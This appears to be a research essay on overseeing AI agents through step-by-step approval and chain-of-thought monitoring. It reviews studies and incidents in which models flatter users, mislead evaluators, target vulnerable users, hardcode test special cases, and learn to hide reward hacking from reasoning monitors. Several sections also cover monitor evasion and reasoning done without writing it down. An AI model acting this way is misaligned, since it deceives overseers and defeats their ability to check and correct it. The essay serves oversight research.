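The standard early study of flattery is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, they found that sycophancy is a general property of models trained on human feedback. In preference data from the AI company Anthropic, raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs. Training AI models to score well on a learned model of those preferences sometimes led them to agree with the user instead of answering truthfully.

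A rater's bias can be slight and still have a large effect. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with one that agrees with a mistaken user, and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The usual kind of reward model, which converts preference rates into scores, gives the agreeable answer an advantage of

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Suppose training then maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

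e^(0.20/β)

With β at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), Shapira and colleagues (2026) showed formally how training on human feedback amplifies sycophancy, with the reward model's preferences overriding the original model's better-calibrated answers.

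Developers have encountered this problem in their products. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

A bad step can win approval even if overseers are not biased on average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. If the same happened under step-by-step approval, an agent could learn to behave badly only with careless overseers, and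 an audit by careful ones would miss it.

### More convincing without being more correct

Persuasion is harder to measure than flattery, because the researcher needs to know the truth as well as people's verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then had people judge each model's work from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

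| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of people's verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

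Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence from the story. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

The programming reward shows how omission arises. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available. Training then improved the behavior an evaluator would check, but the reward didn't cover the rest of the program's behavior.

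Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this effect to major bugs in the training code. The code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward models did not see the story at all. That left persuasion as almost the only thing training could improve. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story and used a newer model, correct answers rose along with the reward. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. Wen's team replied that people with limited time cannot check long documents either.

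The models in the study did mislead its human evaluators, but the study is poor evidence that ordinary chatbot training has this effect. It is better evidence about what happens when neither the agent nor the judge has the information that honest work requires. An overseer who joins a project at step 200 often lacks that information. The agent usually has it, because it has worked on the project from the start, and an agent that can do the work has less need to bluff.

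*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence for the broader pattern. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, four forms of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering is the most worrying for an overseer because checking whether each statement is true would not reveal it.

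### When the judge is a language model

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model. Wang and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that the agent then learns to satisfy one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and its preferences about wording. They use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as length and deferential formatting, that survive when a judge reduces many considerations to one score. An agent can produce these traits more easily than better reasoning.

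In one of Tiwari and colleagues' runs, almost half the gain in score came from wording alone. A fixed judge is also easier to game than a crowd of people, because its quirks stay the same at every step of training.

A common precaution is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for the billing agent might award one point each for naming a cause, citing the relevant file, keeping the change small, adding a test and explaining the risks. The special case for customer 1042 can earn all five points even though it names the wrong cause and tests only that customer. An honest repair that touches three files may lose the point for size and earn four. The rubric reduces the influence of the judge's tastes, but the agent can exploit whatever the list omits. Wang and colleagues include rubric grading among the settings in which models conceal errors and exploit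 a judge's blind spots. Their survey classifies these failures but does not measure how often rubrics prevent them.

### Subordinates who report what the boss believes

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that whenever a firm relies on subjective evaluation, workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion, even if the supervisor isn't vain. In the model, as described in the blog post *Why Yes Men*, a supervisor wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it, and a worker can get a better estimate by making an effort. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the supervisor can encourage effort only by paying more when the worker's report is close to the supervisor's own estimate. This stops working if the worker can find out that estimate.

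Suppose an agent has to estimate how many hours a database upgrade will take. Its own measurement indicates 10 hours, with an error variance of 1. It infers from the overseer's messages that the overseer expects about 4 hours. The overseer's estimate has an error variance of 4, and the agent's reading of it adds another 1. Each piece of evidence deserves a weight of one over its variance, so without other information the best estimate of the true time is

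(10 · 1 + 4 · 1/5) / (1 + 1/5) = 9 hours

If the agent's reward depends on matching the overseer, it should predict the overseer's estimate instead. Its reading is now the precise evidence, with a variance of 1, and its own measurement is the vague evidence, with a variance of 5:

(10 · 1/5 + 4 · 1) / (1/5 + 1) = 5 hours

The agent estimates that the answer is about 9, but it does best by reporting 5. The overseer is judging reasonably, because it has no better standard to compare the report with.

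This part of the theory applies well to trained models. Prompts often reveal what a user believes, and training can reinforce agreement without the model inferring why agreement is rewarded. The firm's remedy is a weaker fit. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best by giving up incentive pay, which in Prat's summary produces full honesty and minimum effort. The equivalent for an agent would be to leave some judgments out of the training reward. The model would keep whatever honesty and skill it already had, but approval would no longer improve either.

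The trade-off may be avoidable. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. But it is unclear how a developer would design the equivalent for an overseer whose errors nobody has identified.

A simpler defence is for the boss to hide the estimate until the worker has reported. *Why Yes Men* points out, however, that real bosses usually make their opinions plain, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. An AI overseer may reveal its estimate without any such motive, because the instructions to the agent often show what the overseer expects it to find.

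An adviser can also distort its recommendations without any wish to please. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who can also reject them all. The two agree about which project is best, but the adviser gives no weight to the value of rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, the adviser favours projects that look better, even if a different one would be better for both of them. The billing agent could be in this position if it knew that rewriting the invoice loop was the best repair but hard to defend. It might then propose a small patch because it expected the overseer to accept the patch but refuse the rewrite.

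### When watching the action makes things worse

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) asks when watching an expert's actions leaves an employer worse off. Prat's main example applies to a consultant who must decide whether to repair a database or a network, which are equally likely to be at fault. Half of all consultants are skilled, but no one, including the consultants themselves, knows which ones. A skilled consultant always recognises a database fault but can only guess when the network is at fault. An unskilled consultant always guesses. The consultant wants to appear skilled.

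Suppose the employer sees which repair the consultant chose and later learns where the fault was. If consultants followed their evidence, the employer would put these probabilities on the consultant being skilled:

| Repair chosen | Database was at fault | Network was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Network | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing the database never looks worse and sometimes looks better, so a consultant repairs the database even when their evidence points to the network. The employer gets the right repair half the time and learns nothing about anyone's skill.

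Now suppose the employer sees only whether the repair worked. A success raises the probability that the consultant is skilled to 3/5 and a failure lowers it to 2/5, whichever repair the consultant chose. The consultant then does best by following the evidence, and the repair works 5/8 of the time.

Watching can also help the employer. If skilled consultants also recognised network faults at least three-quarters of the time, they could safely be honest under observation, and the employer would learn more by watching. Prat proves that fear of visible failure deters conformity. The less likely the consequences are to become visible, the less of the action an employer can observe without encouraging conformity. This is a problem for MONA, in which the overseer must score the action without waiting for the consequences.

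The analogy holds where the agent knows something the overseer doesn't and some actions look more competent than others. If the agent's evidence points to a rare cause, investigating the usual cause may still score higher. Training would then make the agent more conventional, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. In one respect the agent's case is worse than the consultant's, because a fixed reward model keeps rewarding the conventional choice. Prat's employer, by contrast, draws correct conclusions from what is visible, so conformity wastes information but doesn't mislead the employer.

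But Prat also assumes that the employer observes consequences accurately. An agent that writes its own tests can make a bad repair appear to work, and an employer who chose not to observe the agent's action would then have no reliable way to judge the repair. Prat's argument is therefore strongest for steps whose results the agent cannot manipulate.

The real-world evidence is only suggestive. Prat cites a 1992 comparison by Lakonishok and colleagues, who found that American pension funds had lower returns than mutual funds. Professional investors monitor pension funds closely and hear managers explain their strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns.

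*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, argues that seeing the consequences can also do harm. An expert whose results are visible tends to choose the option most likely to turn out right, which is a mistake when one error does far more harm than the other. If a change to the billing records has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of deleting them, an expert who wants to be right will recommend the change.

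### How large should a step be?

Most tasks have a natural step size, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. When the developer can choose the size, Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

A larger step gives the agent more places to hide something. Suppose the overseer has time to read 100 lines, chosen at random, and one line contains the special case. The overseer has a 50% chance of finding it in a change of 200 lines, but only a 5% chance in a change of 2,000 lines.

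Very small steps are also hard to judge, because an overseer can tell little from each one about what the agent is doing. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, one reader imagined an agent that uses a computer in steps of about ten tokens, enough to click one button. Shah advised much larger steps, with perhaps 100 such actions in each. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. He expected this to be safe and to prevent many simple mistakes.

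Shah thought that occasional mistakes by the overseer would do limited damage. An overseer who approves a click on the wrong link sees the wrong page at the next step and can approve going back. The agent is somewhat inefficient but still useful. This reply applies when the agent is weaker than its overseer, as the commenter had described, and when someone can undo its steps.

The overseer can read the entire record of a project and still score only the latest action, so reading more does not lengthen the optimisation horizon. However, it takes more time, and the overseer has to rely on a record that the agent largely wrote.

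### Giving the overseer help

The main defense against single-step hacks is to strengthen the overseer so that fewer bad steps look good. One method is to train another model to write critiques of each step. Another is debate, in which a second model argues against the step to a judge. When the billing agent submits its special case, the opponent is rewarded for pointing out that other customers are still paying twice. Debate should work well against omissions and misleading arguments, because this reward gives the opponent a reason to look for them, but less well against flattery and tuning. Both debaters can appeal to what the judge already believes, and if they do so equally well, the outcome will depend on the judge's prejudice.

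The best-known test used the same collection of stories as Wen and colleagues. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who could not read the story. Compared with judging without help, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, but each debater had an opponent, unlike the persuasive model in Wen and colleagues' study.

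More recent results are mixed. Juneja and colleagues' step judge, hardened against deceptive wrong steps, produced a better mathematics model. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge became much more accurate, but the model trained on its verdicts still got worse in the end. Assistance clearly helps people and models judge fixed examples. It is harder to establish whether it still helps when an agent trains against the assisted judge, and these experiments cover only mathematics and short pieces of writing.

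Reading the agent's internal activity can also help. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that was almost perfect at recognising flaws deliberately trained into a model, but it did no better than chance on their own misleading models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a detector tested on planted deception will find the kind that training produces by accident. Flattery may be easier to find, since *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* reports that Genadi and colleagues traced it to specific components of a network.

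Helping the overseer takes computing power as well. The commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post imagined spending 10,000 tokens of debate on every ten-token action, a thousand times as much text as the agent writes. With steps of 100 actions, the same debate would be only ten times as much. The commenter also asked whether the agent would learn to hack the judges during training, and suggested using copies of the agent with more time to think as judges, so that they improve as the agent does. Shah saw no need for debate with such a weak agent, and thought a person or an ordinary language model could supervise it. Copies are an appealing option for stronger agents, but they may share the agent's blind spots. Wang and colleagues warn that models and judges that adapt to each other often stabilise such blind spots instead of removing them.

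### How much harm can an oversold step do?

Karnofsky responds that an agent that oversells its proposals is a nuisance rather than a route to catastrophe, and Byrnes largely agrees. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it goes out and that the boss will then judge the draft. Such an employee might exaggerate shamelessly but would not care what the email could achieve. Byrnes considers this exaggeration much less bad than an agent manipulating its auditors into helping it escape. Farquhar and colleagues add that a single action offers fewer ways to undermine an evaluation, and that a single-step hack is more likely to produce useless work than dangerous work.

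The proposal that scores best isn't necessarily honest. Byrnes also worries that an agent good at predicting how its auditors will react could use that skill for other kinds of manipulation.

The amount of harm also depends on the step itself, whatever the agent's motive. If a convincing explanation leads an overseer to approve deleting the only backup, the deletion can't be undone. An oversold step can also mislead the overseer later, even though training didn't reward the agent for that. An overseer who wrongly believed at step three that the tests were thorough will trust them at step nine. The reassuring view is therefore most plausible when steps are small and reversible and the overseer has some record of the work that the agent didn't write.

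## What happens when the thing approved is the model's written reasoning?

Many current models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. An overseer who can read it sees more than the agent's argument for its own work. When the billing agent submits its special case for customer 1042, it may describe a careful repair in its message but write in its chain of thought that the test only uses that one customer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that, in almost every setting studied, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor.

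An agent's chain of thought is only a proxy for the computation that picks its actions, so training can change the text without changing the actions. This can happen when a developer lowers the agent's reward whenever a monitor finds that its reasoning mentions cheating, much as a process reward model gives a low score to a bad step in a mathematical solution.

Suppose passing the tests earns 1, and mentioning a special case in the reasoning subtracts 0.5. An honest repair passes 60% of the time, and a special case always passes. An honest repair then earns 0.6 on average, a special case mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5, and an unmentioned one earns 1, so the model still does best by cheating without mentioning it.

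If the agent starts out honest in 50% of attempts, openly cheating in 49% and silently cheating in 1%, its average reward is 0.555. Honest work earns 0.045 more than that average, and silent cheating earns 0.445 more. At first, honest repairs mostly replace open cheating because silent cheating is so rare, and the penalty seems to be working. But silent cheating has about ten times the advantage of honest work, so it eventually takes over.

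*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warns that it may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### Penalising thoughts about cheating

In the best-known study of such a penalty, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a language model against a monitor that looked for misbehaviour in its chain of thought. They found that the model could learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists four later studies that also found that pressure from a monitor can make reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives the Baker result as the reason for the company's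 policy against grading chains of thought directly.

Google later produced similar evidence by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the incident, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

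If those solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The rise in hacking may have another cause, since training on a flawed reward tends to increase hacking anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

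### Accidents with released models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both mistakenly let some graders, the models that score a record of the agent's work, see the chain of thought while training models they later released. By May 2026, OpenAI had found that this affected several of its models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would damage monitorability.

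Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but calls the evidence only moderately strong. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed about constant. The review describes a scenario that would fit both findings, in which the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marks down only those. Over a very long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning it. The general measure would not change, because the rest of the reasoning would look the same.

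OpenAI also ran experiments with more training samples than in the real incidents and, with one exception, found no change in various properties of the reasoning. The review accepts this for the properties tested, but notes that training may affect rare admissions at a different speed. It puts the chance that the accident suppressed such admissions at about 3%.

The Anthropic accident was larger. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the company exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One commenter argued that this could not have mattered because the reward in the affected tasks (computer use, office work, and some science and engineering problems) depends on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a grader looking only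 for task completion would still mark down a stated intention to cheat. The first commenter is right if a fixed program checks the result, but the reply is more convincing if the grader is a language model that reads the whole record.

### Silence without a penalty

In all these cases, the natural explanation for the missing thoughts is that training punished them. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment seems to fit, since a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. But a run with the penalty accidentally reversed gave much the same result, which counts against this explanation.

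With the sign swapped, a summary that openly named the nationality could earn a bonus of up to 1, plus another 1 if it led to a correct decision, while a coded summary could earn only the 1 for the decision. The agent still didn't learn to name the nationality openly during training, even though doing so could earn up to twice as much reward.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training, which discourages open bias in matters such as loans, had already given the model a strong tendency not to mention nationality. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. If the model names the applicant's nationality in one summary out of 100,000, a run with 20,000 summaries will probably contain no example to reward. But some summaries will happen to sound a little warmer about one nationality than another, and training can strengthen that difference. This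 explanation fits the finding that the monitor almost never detected a mention of nationality during training.

The explanation remains a guess, because it rests on one accidental run and the researchers did not repeat the training with a model that lacked this tendency. Work by Arditi and colleagues gives it some support. In their variant of the loan task, models also learned to encode their reasoning when the reward favoured using nationality, even without a monitor.

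If Farquhar and colleagues are right, a developer can cause a model to leave a hack out of its written reasoning without ever penalising thoughts about that hack. Ordinary safety training first teaches the model not to reason openly about deceiving people. Later training on a flawed reward then reinforces deception. The model may become deceptive without ever writing about deception, and removing the monitor from the later training would not help.

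Yan and Hewitt tested a simpler case, in which the reward was flawed but depended only on the final output. They trained three open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. For each task they trained one copy on a reward that matched the stated goal and another on a reward that favoured something else.

| Task | Stated goal | What the flawed reward favoured | Hacking after flawed training |
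|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging two responses that people liked equally | Score them equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 93–100% |
| Programming | Pass all ten tests | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% |

The copies trained on the correct reward hacked 5% of the time on average. A monitor read the chains of thought and judged whether each model was pursuing the stated goal. It flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts. In the word-limit task, outputs could be three times too long even though the reasoning was mainly about how to stay within the limit.

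Yan and Hewitt measured monitorability as the share of the badly trained model's attempts that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of the well-trained model's attempts that it left unflagged. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags attempts by coin toss scores 0.25. The average score was 0.17, worse than the coin toss, mainly because the monitor accepted the reasoning and seldom flagged anything.

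The reward ignored these models' written reasoning, so they had no reason to hide anything in it. Yan and Hewitt think the models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for, while training separately changed what they produced. The result applies best to simple habits such as writing too much, which a model can do without planning or reasoning about it. The study does not show that a model could carry out a complicated scheme this way, and Farquhar and colleagues mention the hope that such schemes will have to be worked out in the written reasoning.

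Training on outputs can also change the style of the reasoning, which researchers call spillover. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that the accidental training on the reasoning is not the main cause. He thinks the models' reasoning and answers are not sharply separated, so training that polishes the answers also polishes the reasoning.

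### Hard problems without visible reasoning

The hope that a model needs written reasoning to carry out a difficult scheme depends on how much it can work out without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in December 2026 that this ability has grown quickly. It gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

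These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty and may not apply to other kinds of work. Still, a programmer could probably think of a special case for one customer in only a few minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, its chain of thought may never have to mention the idea.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often they omit content in ordinary use. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

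Nine months earlier, the second of these abilities had looked reassuringly weak. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, found that leading reasoning models had little control over what their reasoning contained. But there were exceptions. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, still stronger than that of any current model in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

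OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. The first ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity (better text prediction) after initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

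This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier finding that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not noticeably reduce monitorability. A model can gain control over its reasoning without using it to mislead anyone. But a model that can do the task without writing out its reasoning can change that text more freely. In the billing example, silent cheating started at 1% of attempts. If a stronger model starts at 10%, the same penalty will produce silent cheating much sooner.

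Developers aim for lower perplexity when they train a better base model, so they can hardly avoid this cause. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks every leading developer to publish how what its models can do without writing out their reasoning changes as perplexity falls, as OpenAI has done.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

The strictest policy is never to reward or penalise the chain of thought. OpenAI and Google both aim for this, arguing that a monitor is more useful as a source of evidence than as a source of reward. A clean chain of thought is some evidence of clean behaviour if the monitor has played no part in training, but it is much weaker evidence once training has selected for clean chains of thought.

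The accidents show that the policy is harder to follow than it sounds, but developers can check for mistakes with little effort. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, such a sample will almost certainly include at least one. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of that size would have at most a 1% chance of catching it. For rare errors, the post suggests an automatic test that alters only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

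Not grading a model's reasoning does not prevent spillover or stop the model from getting better at reasoning it doesn't write down. For this reason, Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. Models also learn from the outputs of earlier models, so a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning even if no one graded its reasoning during training.

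A developer can also choose models whose reasoning is easier to read. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger model that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. Choosing such a model puts no pressure on the content of the reasoning, but it uses more computing power.

### Private thoughts and a public step

In a comment in an online discussion of process-based feedback, Caleb Biddulph proposed a way to combine unscored reasoning with step-by-step approval. At each step, the model thinks privately about how to win the overseer's approval, then presents a finished step. The process reward model scores only the finished step, and as in MONA, that score is the only reward the step receives. The model can still hack a single step, which a monitor that reads the private thoughts is supposed to catch.

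The two parts complement each other because an overseer most needs to know what the agent was thinking when a step merely looks good. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that MONA might keep models from learning to encode their reasoning. MONA gives no reward for a coded hint that helps only a later step, like the late summaries in the loan experiment.

But hiding the thoughts from the grader does not stop training from affecting them, because each update changes the computation that produced both the thoughts and the step. Like the rewards Biddulph proposes, Yan and Hewitt's flawed rewards depended only on the output, and their monitor still missed 82% of the hacks. Biddulph's proposal should work better for hacks that take some planning, because the model is more likely to write the plan down.

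The developer also has to decide what to do when the monitor finds an attempt to game approval. Penalising the attempt, or discarding it and training on the rest, would bring the monitor's verdict back into training. It is safer to repair the approval rule instead. If the monitor finds the trick with customer 1042 in the agent's reasoning, the overseer can start checking other customers' bills. The special case will then score badly whether or not the agent mentions it.

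### Accepting some pressure

Some researchers think that training can make reasoning more informative if it rewards the right property. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output, whether that output is good or bad. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning C reduces uncertainty about the output O:

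I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose the billing agent uses the special case in half its attempts and makes an honest repair in the other half. Before reading its reasoning, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If the reasoning always shows which, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning always describes an honest repair, we learn nothing from it and the mutual information is 0. This reward favours the first kind of reasoning, while a penalty on bad thoughts would favour the second.

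The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of misbehaviour. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tested it on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after shortening, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. The method made the reasoning easier to monitor in every case. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

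This reward is still a proxy. A model might earn it by announcing what it will do without giving its real reasons, which would help a monitor catch the act but reveal little about why the model did it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains survive further training and new pressure from monitors, and whether they are compatible with concise reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy changes the prompt and leaves the reward as it is. They collect attempts that earned different rewards and ask a language model to describe what the reward seems to favour. They test the descriptions in an untrained model's prompt, keep the one that raises its reward most, and then train with that description in the prompt. They don't need to know about the flaw beforehand. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure, and one model's reasoning on the programming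 task now included "We need to produce buggy solution". The model still hacks because hacking still earns reward, but a developer who reads that sentence knows which reward to fix.

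## Does training on approval produce an agent that seeks approval?

A training signal determines which actions become more common, but not what the agent is trying to achieve when it takes them. An agent trained on step-by-step approval might pursue approval, the project's success, or something unrelated that approval helps it get. It might also have no particular goal and just follow habits. All these agents can behave alike throughout training. Their behavior differs when circumstances change, for instance when the overseer goes on holiday and a script approves every step.

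Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about MONA concerns the incentives in training, not the motives that drive the trained agent's choices. Removing an incentive removes one reason training would strengthen a motive. But the model may have picked up the motive from its pretraining text, or the motive may accompany something that does earn approval. Conversely, rewarding one trick may teach the agent only that trick, without a wider interest in gaming.

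*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two older cases in which a model learned something other than what it was trained to do. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. An X-ray classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture rather than the signs of pneumonia.

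### One score fits several motives

In a policy gradient method, the update after a step has roughly this form:

Δθ ∝ (score − average score) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the network, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and the last term is the change to θ that makes the action more likely. Under myopic approval, the score is the overseer's rating of that step alone.

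The formula includes the action and its score but not the reason for the action. If the billing agent writes a test that covers every customer, it gets the same rating whether it did so to gain approval, to make the bills correct, or because it always writes a test after opening a file. The update strengthens whichever computation produced the test.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, applies this reasoning to an imagined coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that wants the reward itself would do as well as possible in training. An agent with some long-term goal would do equally well if it works out that high-scoring models get deployed and gain influence, and so would an agent with a patchwork of narrow drives that together happen to collect all the reward.

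The essay argues that varied training disfavors the patchwork, which has no suitable habit for a new kind of task, while an agent that wants reward can work out how to get it. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough. The motive the developer intended is at a disadvantage wherever the score is wrong, because an agent that only wants correct bills will pass up points it could get by adding a special case. That disadvantage may not be decisive, since many current models probably finish training without ever trying the hacks that would have been rewarded. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the original leaves out an important influence, the agent's own reflection on what it wants.

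### What researchers expect

Ngo and Shah disagreed about the value of approval but agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily make an agent think myopically. An agent rated one step at a time is still rewarded for thinking about later steps, because a good first step usually belongs to a good plan. It is unclear whether the agent would ever give up approval on the current step for the sake of its plan.

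Byrnes thinks it might. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he explains how an agent could come to care about the future even though every update is myopic. To predict an audit, the agent must anticipate how the project will turn out, because the auditors' expectations affect their verdict. Steps that the agent expects to turn out well therefore tend to score well. An agent that simply likes certain outcomes will also score well, and training will strengthen that preference.

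Byrnes concedes that training will correct the agent whenever it sacrifices immediate approval. But suppose the step the agent prefers is also the highest-scoring one in 98 of 100 training situations. Training then strengthens that preference 98 times and works against it twice. The agent may not meet a situation where its preferred step and the highest-scoring step differ sharply until after training, and a capable agent might exploit that situation on its first attempt, before anyone can correct it.

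During hours of private deliberation, an agent builds up planning skill and knowledge of its auditors, which would also help it pursue a goal of its own. Byrnes is not worried about this if the agent can do only a little hidden computation per step, but he doubts that such an agent could do much useful work. He is less worried about a model that gets almost all its abilities from imitating human text, since it would probably plan only in ways typical of humans.

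In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's habits but does not usually become its goal. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, which are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thought about it.

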